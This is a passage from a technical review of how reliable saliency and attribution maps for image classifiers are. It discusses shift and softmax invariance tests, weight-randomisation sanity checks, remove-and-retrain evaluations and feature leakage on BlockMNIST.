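Their score, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the map for $x$ and the maps for such images. Lower scores are better. They generate these images by training a separate generative adversarial network for each original. One part of the network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original, while extra loss terms control the logit and the label.

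Kiourti and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they compared a well-trained network with one trained for only one or two passes through the data. On chest X-rays, for example, the networks' accuracies were 94.5 and 76.5 per cent. An older score, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked the methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. The new score ranked the methods the same way for both networks on every dataset.

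A test of methods should rank them the same way however well the network was trained. But a consistent ranking could also arise if some methods produce larger numbers than others, and consistency doesn't show that the ranking is right. The condition on outputs was also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high $\delta$, and their example images use a value of 5. If a rival class's logit stays fixed, a change of 5 alters the odds between the two classes by a factor of about 150. A much tighter limit would still admit the ripple function. Similar outputs are better evidence of similar computation than a shared label is, but they don't guarantee it.

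### A map that never changes

A method that returns the same map for every input satisfies the norm perfectly, with $L = 0$, but gives no information about the model. It would also get perfect scores for relative output stability and on Kiourti and colleagues' measure, because the change in the map is zero in both. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their benchmark would give a high score to a method whose maps were identical but wrong.

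A real method can be stable partly because its maps leave out detail. In the benchmark by Kiourti and colleagues, the most stable method was Grad-CAM, which for the convolutional networks typically enlarges a 7 by 7 grid to the size of the image. A grid that coarse can't show small changes, whether or not they matter to the model. The benchmark also measured fidelity, the correlation between the importance a map assigns to a set of pixels and the drop in the logit when those pixels are replaced. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients was less stable and had higher fidelity. Fidelity is an imperfect test because replacing pixels creates unnatural images, but these results are a reason not to choose a method by its stability alone.

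### Small shifts and pixel counts

Even if two maps should be the same, researchers have to choose how to measure the difference between them. Ghorbani and colleagues mainly used the overlap among the most salient pixels. If a map consists of a bright vertical line one pixel wide and the line moves one pixel to the right, this overlap falls from 100 per cent to zero, although a person would hardly notice the change.

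Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes random noise look like a strong attack. Their correction also counts near misses. If $T$ is the set of the $k$ most salient pixels before the perturbation and $T'$ the set afterwards, the usual overlap and one of their locality-sensitive (LENS) scores are

$$\frac{|T \cap T'|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|T \cap N_w(T')|}{k}$$

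where $N_w(T')$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $T'$. A second score swaps the two sets. For one attacked flower photograph, the plain overlap was 14 per cent, and with $w = 2$ the two scores were 62 and 40 per cent. They also try selecting salient pixels that are spread out, by barring any pixel too close to one already chosen. Their results for random noise on ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 and $k = 1{,}000$, were:

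| Attribution method | Plain overlap | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% | 84% |

The higher figures need to be compared with what unrelated maps would score by chance. With $w = 3$, each pixel has a window of 49 pixels around it, and the windows of 1,000 randomly scattered pixels cover about 60 per cent of an ImageNet picture. Two unrelated maps with scattered bright pixels would therefore score about 60 per cent. With the spread-out selection they would score roughly 75 per cent, because the windows overlap less. By chance, plain overlap would be only about 2 per cent, so the corrected scores can make the maps look more stable than they are.

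Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps for flower photographs, one from before a perturbation and one from after. They reported that about 70 per cent of the answers agreed with their score rather than with plain overlap. They counted an answer as agreement if the person found the maps different but thought both fitted the image, or preferred the map from the perturbed image. The survey therefore partly measures how plausible the maps look, and it can't show that both maps explain the model in the same way.

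Other choices about measurement matter as much. For the same integrated-gradients maps on ImageNet, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report 0.71 for structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, 0.60 for rank agreement, and 0.06 for overlap among the top 100 values. They rescale rank agreement so that 0.5 means no correlation, so 0.60 is a correlation of only about 0.2. An overlap of 0.06 on their scale means about 11 shared values out of 100, far more than chance would give. Some of their perturbations rotate the image by 15 degrees or shift it by 20 pixels, and they compare the maps without realigning them, so a map that followed the object perfectly would lose points for moving with it.

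Fragility under deliberate attack is harder to attribute to the measure. Kamath and colleagues repeated the attack on the most salient pixels, using SqueezeNet and integrated gradients on ImageNet. When they allowed for shifts of up to three pixels, the score after random noise rose from 31 to 85 per cent, but the score after the attack rose only from 5 to about 30 per cent, well below what scattered, unrelated pixels would get. Much of the apparent fragility under random noise may therefore come from how the measure counts pixels, whereas the attack moved the bright areas to other parts of the picture.

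## Maps that change while the model's function stays the same

When an image changes, the model may respond differently to it, so a changed map doesn't prove that the attribution method is flawed. A cleaner test holds fixed whatever the map is supposed to explain. If the map still changes, the method must be responsible. Researchers can also do the reverse and destroy what a network has learned. If the map then barely changes, it can't have been showing what the network had learned.

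Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a strict version of the first test, called implementation invariance. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, however differently they are built, and a method should give both the same maps. The input gradient passes because a derivative depends only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can fail because their maps can also depend on how the layers are arranged. Training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, so a user of these methods could get different maps from models that behave identically.

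### Shifting the inputs and cancelling the shift

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a further requirement, input invariance: a method should be only as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. They added the same vector $m$ to every image and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$,

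$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The later layers receive the same values as before, so the second network's output for the shifted image equals the first network's output for the original. The weights and the input gradient are also the same.

A neuron with a single weight of 2 and a bias of 0 has an activation of 1 when its input is 0.5. Shifting the input by $-1$, to $-0.5$, and raising the bias to 2 to compensate leaves the activation at $2 \times (-0.5) + 2 = 1$. The gradient is 2 in both cases. Gradient times input, a common attribution method, gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ before the shift and $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$ after it. The map therefore shows the same pixel raising the activation before the shift and lowering it afterwards, although the neuron responds exactly as it did before.

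Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a three-layer network with 1,024 ReLU units per layer, which classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. The first network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second took values from $-1$ to 0. The plain gradient gave identical maps for both networks. So did Guided Backprop, which works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Methods that divide the output among the pixels had mixed results. One of these methods, Deep Taylor decomposition, divides the output layer by layer, relative to a reference point. It is equivalent to LRP when the reference is zero, and PatternAttribution is a version that estimates the reference from the data.

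| Attribution method | All pixels shifted by −1 | Shifted by a picture of a checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changes |
| LRP | Map changes | Map changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

SmoothGrad passed or failed with the method it averaged. Kindermans and colleagues could also choose a shift to produce a particular map. To make gradient times input display a picture $\hat{s}$ for one digit, they solved $\nabla S(x) \odot (x + m) = \hat{s}$ for the shift $m$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They used a drawing of a cat as $\hat{s}$ and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline.

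### Whether the shifted network is the same case

The two networks are not functionally equivalent in Sundararajan and colleagues' sense. For an input of 0.5, the first neuron in the example outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. The networks agree only when each receives its own version of the image, so implementation invariance does not require their maps to match.

But they differ only by an added constant, as Celsius and kelvins do. A model can make the same predictions from either scale. Yet gradient times input can assign no importance to a temperature recorded as 0 °C and a great deal to the same temperature recorded as 273.15 kelvins, which is an odd result. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the shift test and treats any change in the map as unwanted sensitivity.

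Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, replied that the test is unfair to the zero baseline. The black baseline is the lowest pixel value in the data, so it moves when the data move, while the zero baseline stays where it is. When Tan moved the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, a uniform shift no longer changed the map. The definition of integrated gradients explains why. Writing the baseline after the semicolon and numbering the two networks,

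$$\text{IG}^{(2)}(x + m;\, x') = \text{IG}^{(1)}(x;\, x' - m)$$

Leaving the baseline at $x'$ in the shifted network therefore has the same effect as moving it to $x' - m$ in the original. In the one-neuron example, the zero baseline of the second network corresponds to an input of 1 in the first. If 0 is black and 1 is white, the method now compares the pixel with white instead of black. The score of $-1$ is correct for that comparison, since a white pixel would give an activation of 2.

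The formula holds for any shift, so moving the baseline with the image should restore the map even when the shift differs between pixels. Tan reports that this failed for a cross-shaped shift. The formula rules out that failure if the biases cancel the shift exactly, so Tan's set-up probably differed from the construction.

For integrated gradients, the test mainly shows how much the map depends on the baseline, and how easily someone could change the comparison by accident when changing the pixel encoding. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data to undo the shift would let many of the methods pass, but warn that this wouldn't work for every transformation. Gradient times input is harder to defend because it has no adjustable baseline and treats zero as special even when zero is just a point on an arbitrary scale.

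### A term that the softmax removes

The plain gradient passes the shift test, but Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a different change to the network that alters it. They add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and the softmax removes it again:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

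Adding any differentiable function $g(x)$ to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves the class probabilities, predicted label and loss unchanged for every input, but changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$. Unlike the shift test, this doesn't alter the images, so the inputs and baselines still match.

Suppose a classifier with two inputs has the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits has the following effects at the point $(1, 1)$:

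| | Original | With $5x_2$ added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 and −1 | 6 and 4 |
| Probability of the first class | 88% | 88% |
| Gradient of the first logit | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Gradient of the difference between the logits | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the loss for the first class | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.24, 0) |

A map of the first logit now gives $x_2$ five sixths of the importance, although changing $x_2$ cannot change either probability. The difference between the logits avoids the problem because $g$ cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. The gradient of the loss avoids it too:

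$$\nabla \ell_c = -\nabla S_c + \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k$$

Adding $g$ to every logit contributes $-\nabla g$ to the first term and $\sum_k p_k \nabla g$ to the second. The probabilities sum to one, so the two contributions cancel.

Whether this counts against the method depends on what the map is supposed to explain. The logit has changed, and its gradient correctly reflects the change. The mistake is to read that gradient as explaining why the model chose one class over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings, includes a category for such errors, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. A prediction is a comparison between classes, so a fall in another class's score can be part of the reason for it, but Simonyan and colleagues chose logits to keep other classes' scores out of the map.

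Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid maps based on logit gradients. Their argument proves that these gradients could be arbitrary, but it does not prove that they are arbitrary in ordinary networks. They note that the maps of trained networks are highly structured, and they spend much of their paper trying to explain why. Still, a shared term has no effect on the training loss, so the loss does not keep it small.

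Gradients of other outputs also have drawbacks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) combines the gradients of all the logits, so that the labels compete for each pixel, and reports that using the gradients of the softmax outputs did not work well. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the loss and its gradient are close to zero when a prediction is very confident. In the example, the loss gradient at $x_1 = 5$ is only about $(-0.00009, 0)$, while the gradient of the logit difference is still $(2, 0)$. A little noise left over from training could therefore dominate the loss-gradient map.

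They also show that loss gradients can differ greatly between two models whose losses are nearly identical. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but can change the derivative with respect to each input by as much as $m\epsilon$. This is weaker evidence against the method than the softmax argument, because here the function does change slightly. As with the ripple function, its slope changes too, so the gradient should differ.

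Misleading maps can result from deliberate changes to a model as well as from accidental differences between models. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) altered models to produce misleading maps while keeping their predictions nearly unchanged.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the converse test. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. In the main version, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until no learned weights were left. The networks included an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing.

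When the network's weights were randomized, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, hardly changed. An engineer looking for a fault in a network's weights would learn little from a map that looks the same when the weights are random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to classify. In one example, a bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the absolute values in the old and new maps also stayed high, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, which carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. On MNIST, for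 example, the background is zero, so gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of zero even in a random network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. They point out that if a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have been explaining how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis. They compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. An edge detector would also pass Kindermans and colleagues' test with a uniform shift, because adding a constant to every pixel leaves the edges where they were.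 Maps that stay the same when the function does therefore count in a method's favour only if they also change when the function changes.

### Criticism of the randomisation test

Later work has weakened some of these conclusions but has not rejected the basic idea. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if the test keeps the signs of the scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for images, every method tested that doesn't modify gradients during backpropagation, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights.

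Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to the digit, and similar maps could be correct for both. They designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

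On these tasks, Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random ones, so the method does not ignore the weights altogether. But Yona and Greenfeld rely on example pictures and don't show how often the maps would be right across a dataset. Adebayo and colleagues' practical warning also still applies to ordinary photographs, where Guided Backprop may give a convincing map of a network that has learned nothing.

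A more general problem is that noise improves a method's score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, which researchers often use to compare the maps from before and after. One factor in its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of corresponding patches of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method adds independent noise to each map, the covariance is close to zero and so is the similarity. The method then appears highly sensitive to the weights, even if its maps contain no information about the model. Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of the plain gradient's success in the test may have come from this.

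Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when layers are randomised. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if these don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can respond to it either. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one late layer in a ResNet-34, the new logits were still strongly correlated with the old ones, so the map should have stayed similar too. Even without skip connections, strongly activated regions tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a formula for the chance that a weak group of activations makes a larger positive contribution than a strong one when the weights above are random. If both groups have the same number of activations and every activation in one is at least ten times any in the other, the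 chance is at most about 3 per cent.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by replacing the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though those three had done better under randomisation. The blurred pictures are unnatural too, but this test examines the trained network that people would use. They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey similarly call randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

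*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs: repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and a test that doesn't use similarity scores. Where scores are used, the choice of score can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation of the weights, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, but the overlap between the top 10% of each map was 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity implies that the map ignores the learned weights, while the overlap implies that it depends on them completely. The cosine is misleading because two smooth maps with no negative values can score highly even when their peaks are in different places.

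Other interpretation methods can also give misleading results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study that seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. As an example, the paper passes 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the resulting activations could still predict whether a review was positive with better-than-chance accuracy. The paper recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with the result of the same analysis on a random one.

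### From a changed network to a changed image

The shift test and the softmax argument show that some maps depend on things other than the model's predictions, such as how the pixels are encoded or a term shared by all the logits. They do not show that this dependence makes maps fragile. The plain gradient passes the shift test, and its maps change when the weights are randomised, but Ghorbani and colleagues could rearrange those maps with tiny changes to the image.

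Those attacks hold much less fixed than Kindermans and colleagues did. In the shift test, the two networks agree about the image and about everything near it. For any further change $v$ to the image,

$$f_2(x + m + v) = f_1(x + v)$$

The output therefore responds to changes in the pixels in the same way in both cases. In an attack on a saliency map, the attacker keeps the label the same, and perhaps the score as well, so that $S(x + \delta) \approx S(x)$. But $S(x + \delta + v)$ need not match $S(x + v)$ closely enough to keep the slope the same. The ripple function, for instance, can return to the same score with its slope in $x_2$ reversed.

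*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* nonetheless counts attacks of this kind as evidence that attribution is underdetermined, meaning that very different explanations fit the model equally well. It argues that if the questions a map is meant to answer determined the map, a perturbation that preserved the answers would preserve the map. This holds if the only question is what the model outputs for that image. But an input gradient depends on the model's outputs for slightly different images, which the attack can change, so the paper's reasoning does not refute the argument that fragile maps describe the model correctly.

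The softmax argument is one reason to think the method could be causing some of the fragility. If the term shared by all the logits fluctuates with small changes in the input, the gradient of a single logit will be unstable even where the probabilities are smooth. Researchers could check this by repeating the attacks on maps of the difference between the top two logits. If those maps were much steadier, the choice of a single logit would explain much of the fragility. If they changed just as much, the instability would come from the comparison that decides the label.

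## Correct gradients that miss what the prediction depends on

Even an exact gradient, free of any term that the logits share, may not show which features of an image led the model to its prediction. The input gradient by definition measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would respond to an infinitesimal change in each pixel. A saliency map can be faithful to this sensitivity without being faithful to the prediction's dependence on features, which is what most people who look at the map want to know about.

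A correct gradient can understate or overstate how much a prediction depends on a feature. Where the function is locally flat, a feature that matters can have a gradient near zero, which is the problem integrated gradients was designed to solve. For an example of overstatement, suppose a model scores a scan by adding up the evidence for a tumour in two places, $S = x_1 + x_2$, where each input is 1 if there is a tumour in that place and 0 if not. For a scan with a tumour only in the first place, the whole score comes from $x_1$, but the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the map gives half the importance to the second place, where there is no tumour.

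*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests the assumption that a prediction depends more on the pixels it is more sensitive to, which are those with larger gradients.

### Keeping the top or the bottom pixels

Their test, DiffROAR, adapts remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. Shah and colleagues first train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient. They then make two new versions of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. They train a new network with the same architecture on each version and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way. The score is the difference:

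$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

If the new networks got 70 per cent right with the top pixels and 60 per cent with the bottom pixels, the score would be 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is needed because the original network has never seen images with most of their pixels missing, so its errors might only reflect how unfamiliar those images are. When Shah and colleagues skipped this step, the results were inconsistent across architectures.

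They used a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For standard models, the score was below zero on both datasets when less than 40 per cent of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Robust models scored above zero, and their scores rose with the size of the perturbations used in training.

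Some standard models did better. Simple fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers and about zero on pictures of clothing. With 20 per cent of the pixels kept, standard versions of three other convolutional architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, while robust versions scored about 15. On this evidence, the gradients of standard models often fail to separate useful pixels from useless ones but don't consistently favour the useless ones.

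Shah and colleagues repeated the test with gradients of the loss, and standard ResNets still scored below zero when fewer than 30 per cent of the pixels remained. Terms shared by all the logits cancel out of the loss gradient, so the softmax argument cannot explain this result.

### What retraining measures

A new network may learn from pixels that the original network did not use. Suppose the original recognises cats by their ears alone. A correct map would rank the ears highest and could rank the tail lowest. A new network trained on the lowest-ranked pixels could learn to recognise tails, and its high accuracy would wrongly count against the map.

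*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that what ROAR finds about the retrained model might not hold for the original. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that retraining identifies the variables that matter to overall accuracy, which may not be the ones that matter to a specific prediction. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) leaves ROAR out of its benchmark for a similar reason.

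Shah and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their test. They respond that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. The limitation also applies to robust models, so it could explain the gap between the two kinds of model only if standard networks left more of the useful pixels unused than robust ones did.

The arrangement of the removed pixels can also affect the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset at random. A retrained network got 71 per cent right when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle of the same area. Blurring a saliency map before choosing which pixels to remove also improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. *A Consistent and Efficient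 Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the removed region can by itself reveal the class.

DiffROAR might have the same weakness. If a standard model's largest gradients cluster together while its smallest ones are spread across the picture, the bottom pixels would preserve more of it than the top ones. The score would then fall whether or not the map accurately reflected the model.

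Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, provide a partial replication with standard networks. They removed the 90 per cent of pixels with the highest scores in one version and the lowest scores in another, then retrained the networks on what was left. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks. STL-10 contains somewhat larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

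| Pixels kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Input gradient, top 10% | 94.4% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Input gradient, bottom 10% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| Integrated gradients, top 10% | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |
| Integrated gradients, bottom 10% | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |

Subtracting the bottom row from the top row for each method gives a score much like DiffROAR. The input gradient scores about 5 points on MNIST and slightly below zero on the other two datasets. Integrated gradients score above zero on all three.

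Cai and colleagues argue that the signs of the scores distort such comparisons. They ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so the bottom 10 per cent includes strong evidence for other classes, which a new network can use. In some pictures of a 7, the negative pixels trace out a 1. This may explain why the bottom pixels often did better than random ones. It doesn't explain the main result of Shah and colleagues, who ranked gradients by size, ignoring their signs.

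In another test, Cai and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which keeps most of the original network in place. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.8 per cent with the input gradient's top pixels, 19.1 per cent with random pixels and 31.6 per cent with the top pixels from integrated gradients. The network used some pixels more than others, and integrated gradients identified them better than the input gradient did, so at least part of the input gradient's failure here comes from the method.

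### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

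Standard and robust models both classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the uninformative block to zero, almost no predictions changed, so a map of what the prediction depends on should highlight the digit. The gradients of standard models highlighted both blocks, while those of robust models highlighted only the digit.

As a control, Shah and colleagues trained standard models on images in which the digit was always at the top. These models' gradients highlighted only the digit. The pattern of lines was still there, so its presence alone cannot explain the earlier maps. They concluded that a standard model's gradient highlights the places where informative features appear in other images as well as in the current one, which they called feature leakage. They found the same difference with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

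They also tested integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad, and occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and measures the change in the output. All five highlighted the uninformative block in standard models. In robust models, only LRP on a ResNet-18 still did. Integrated gradients therefore showed feature leakage despite its advantage in the retraining tests.

### Why a standard network can leak features

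Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. In their example, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, and its sign is the label. The other nine numbers are zero, so the last five never carry any information.

The theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, one that makes the smallest margin on the training data as large as possible. Shah and colleagues construct such a classifier. For the ten-number inputs, their solution simplifies to

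$$f(x) = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5}{\sqrt{24}}$$

as long as the sum is between $-1$ and $1$. For an input whose only non-zero number is $x_3 = 1$, the gradient is the same for each of the first five numbers and zero for the last five. The network has learned which five places can matter, but its gradient does not show which one matters here.

The theorem proves that a maximum-margin classifier with this property exists, but not that training always finds it. Shah and colleagues therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number inputs. The standard network gave equal weight to all five relevant places, as the theorem predicts. A network trained to resist changes of up to 0.35 in each number highlighted only the place with the signal. Both networks classified every test example correctly.

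The standard network's gradient is correct and reveals a real weakness. Lowering each of the first five numbers by slightly more than 0.2 makes their sum negative and changes the label. A network that ignored values below some threshold would be harder to fool, and its gradient would be zero in the four empty places. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training produces such a network, but do not prove it.

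Changing the attribution method to integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros would also solve the problem here. All the importance would go to $x_3$, because the other numbers are already at the baseline. This doesn't work for BlockMNIST, because the uninformative block contains lines and so differs from a blank baseline.

### Whether the gradient on the empty block is truthful

The gradient on a BlockMNIST image's uninformative block may be accurate too. A standard model has to recognise digits in both positions, so a faint trace of a digit among the lines could change its score. The control experiment fits this reading, since models trained with the digit always at the top got only about 55 per cent right when it was at the bottom. They had learned little about digits in that position, so their small gradients there were accurate.

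Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but reply that people normally use a saliency map to find the parts of the given image that matter most to the prediction. Someone using the map this way would conclude that the pattern of lines was highly relevant.

The gradient also doesn't reliably indicate how a model would respond to a complete digit in the uninformative block. The robust models too recognise digits in both positions, so replacing the lines with a digit would presumably affect their scores, yet their gradients in that block are close to zero. The size of the gradient there shows only whether a model responds to a faint trace of a digit.

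It is also possible that standard models depend slightly on the lines. Blanking the block left almost every label unchanged, but it may have changed the logits. The occlusion maps suggest that it did, because covering a patch changes its pixels by a large amount, not an infinitesimal one. If so, the maps were partly right about the score even though the lines had almost no effect on the label.

Some later work treats leakage as a fault in the model. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) tries to reduce this reliance through training, using BlockMNIST. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead edit a trained network. They take an image with an artefact and a cleaned copy, find the layer that seems most responsible for the difference, and change its weights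 so that both images produce similar activations.

On BlockMNIST, Yang and colleagues reduced their measure of leakage from 3.60 to 2.42 using a single cleaned image, while accuracy fell only from 99.17 to 99.03 per cent. Changing the model can therefore reduce leakage even when the attribution method stays the same. But the reduction doesn't show that the original predictions relied on the lines, since a model can become less sensitive to something that wasn't affecting its labels.

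### Matching the method to the model

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) make the link between method and model explicit in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, using the example of a model that distinguishes cows from camels. Someone might check that the sky doesn't matter by painting it a uniform colour, but the prediction could change merely because the picture now looks strange. The result of the check therefore depends on how the model handles the painted sky.

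Their attribution method looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the output nearly the same when random values replace all the others:

$$\min_m \|m\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\, \big\| f\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot q\big) - f(x) \big\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for the rest, $\|m\|_0$ counts the pixels kept, and $Q$ is the distribution of replacement values. Bhalla and colleagues prove that the method finds the truly informative pixels if the model is the best possible classifier and is robust to replacements from $Q$, and if the informative pixels contain no redundancy. If the model is not robust to those replacements, the method fails.

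The theorem is partly true by definition, because a matching model is defined as one for which $Q$ gives the smallest sets of pixels. It also concerns robustness to large changes in irrelevant regions, whereas adversarial training uses small changes anywhere in the image. Even so, it shows how the same method can be accurate for one model but not for another.

Cai and colleagues found a similar mismatch between integrated gradients and a Swin transformer. On ImageNet, the method picked out useful pixels for a ResNet-50, but its results for the transformer were almost indistinguishable from random. They suggest that the transformer's output may stay flat over a long stretch of the path from the baseline to the image, or that opposing contributions may cancel along the way. Adding noise to the points on the path restored much of the method's performance.

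These failures are separate from fragility, since nobody had perturbed the images to change the maps. A map that highlights the right features may still be fragile. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the maps of adversarially trained models as sharper but sometimes brittle.

On BlockMNIST, the plain gradient is a good guide to what a robust model's predictions depend on, but it is misleading for a standard model. The gradient is correct for both models, and both have the same accuracy. The fault may therefore lie in using the gradient to find what a standard model's predictions depend on, even if neither the method nor the model is defective by itself.

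## What adversarial training does to saliency maps

On BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues got better maps by changing only the training, not the attribution method. Other researchers have made the same comparison on ordinary photographs. Retraining can affect how closely a map resembles the object, how sparse it is, how stable it is when the image changes slightly, and how faithful it is to the model, but these properties do not always improve together.

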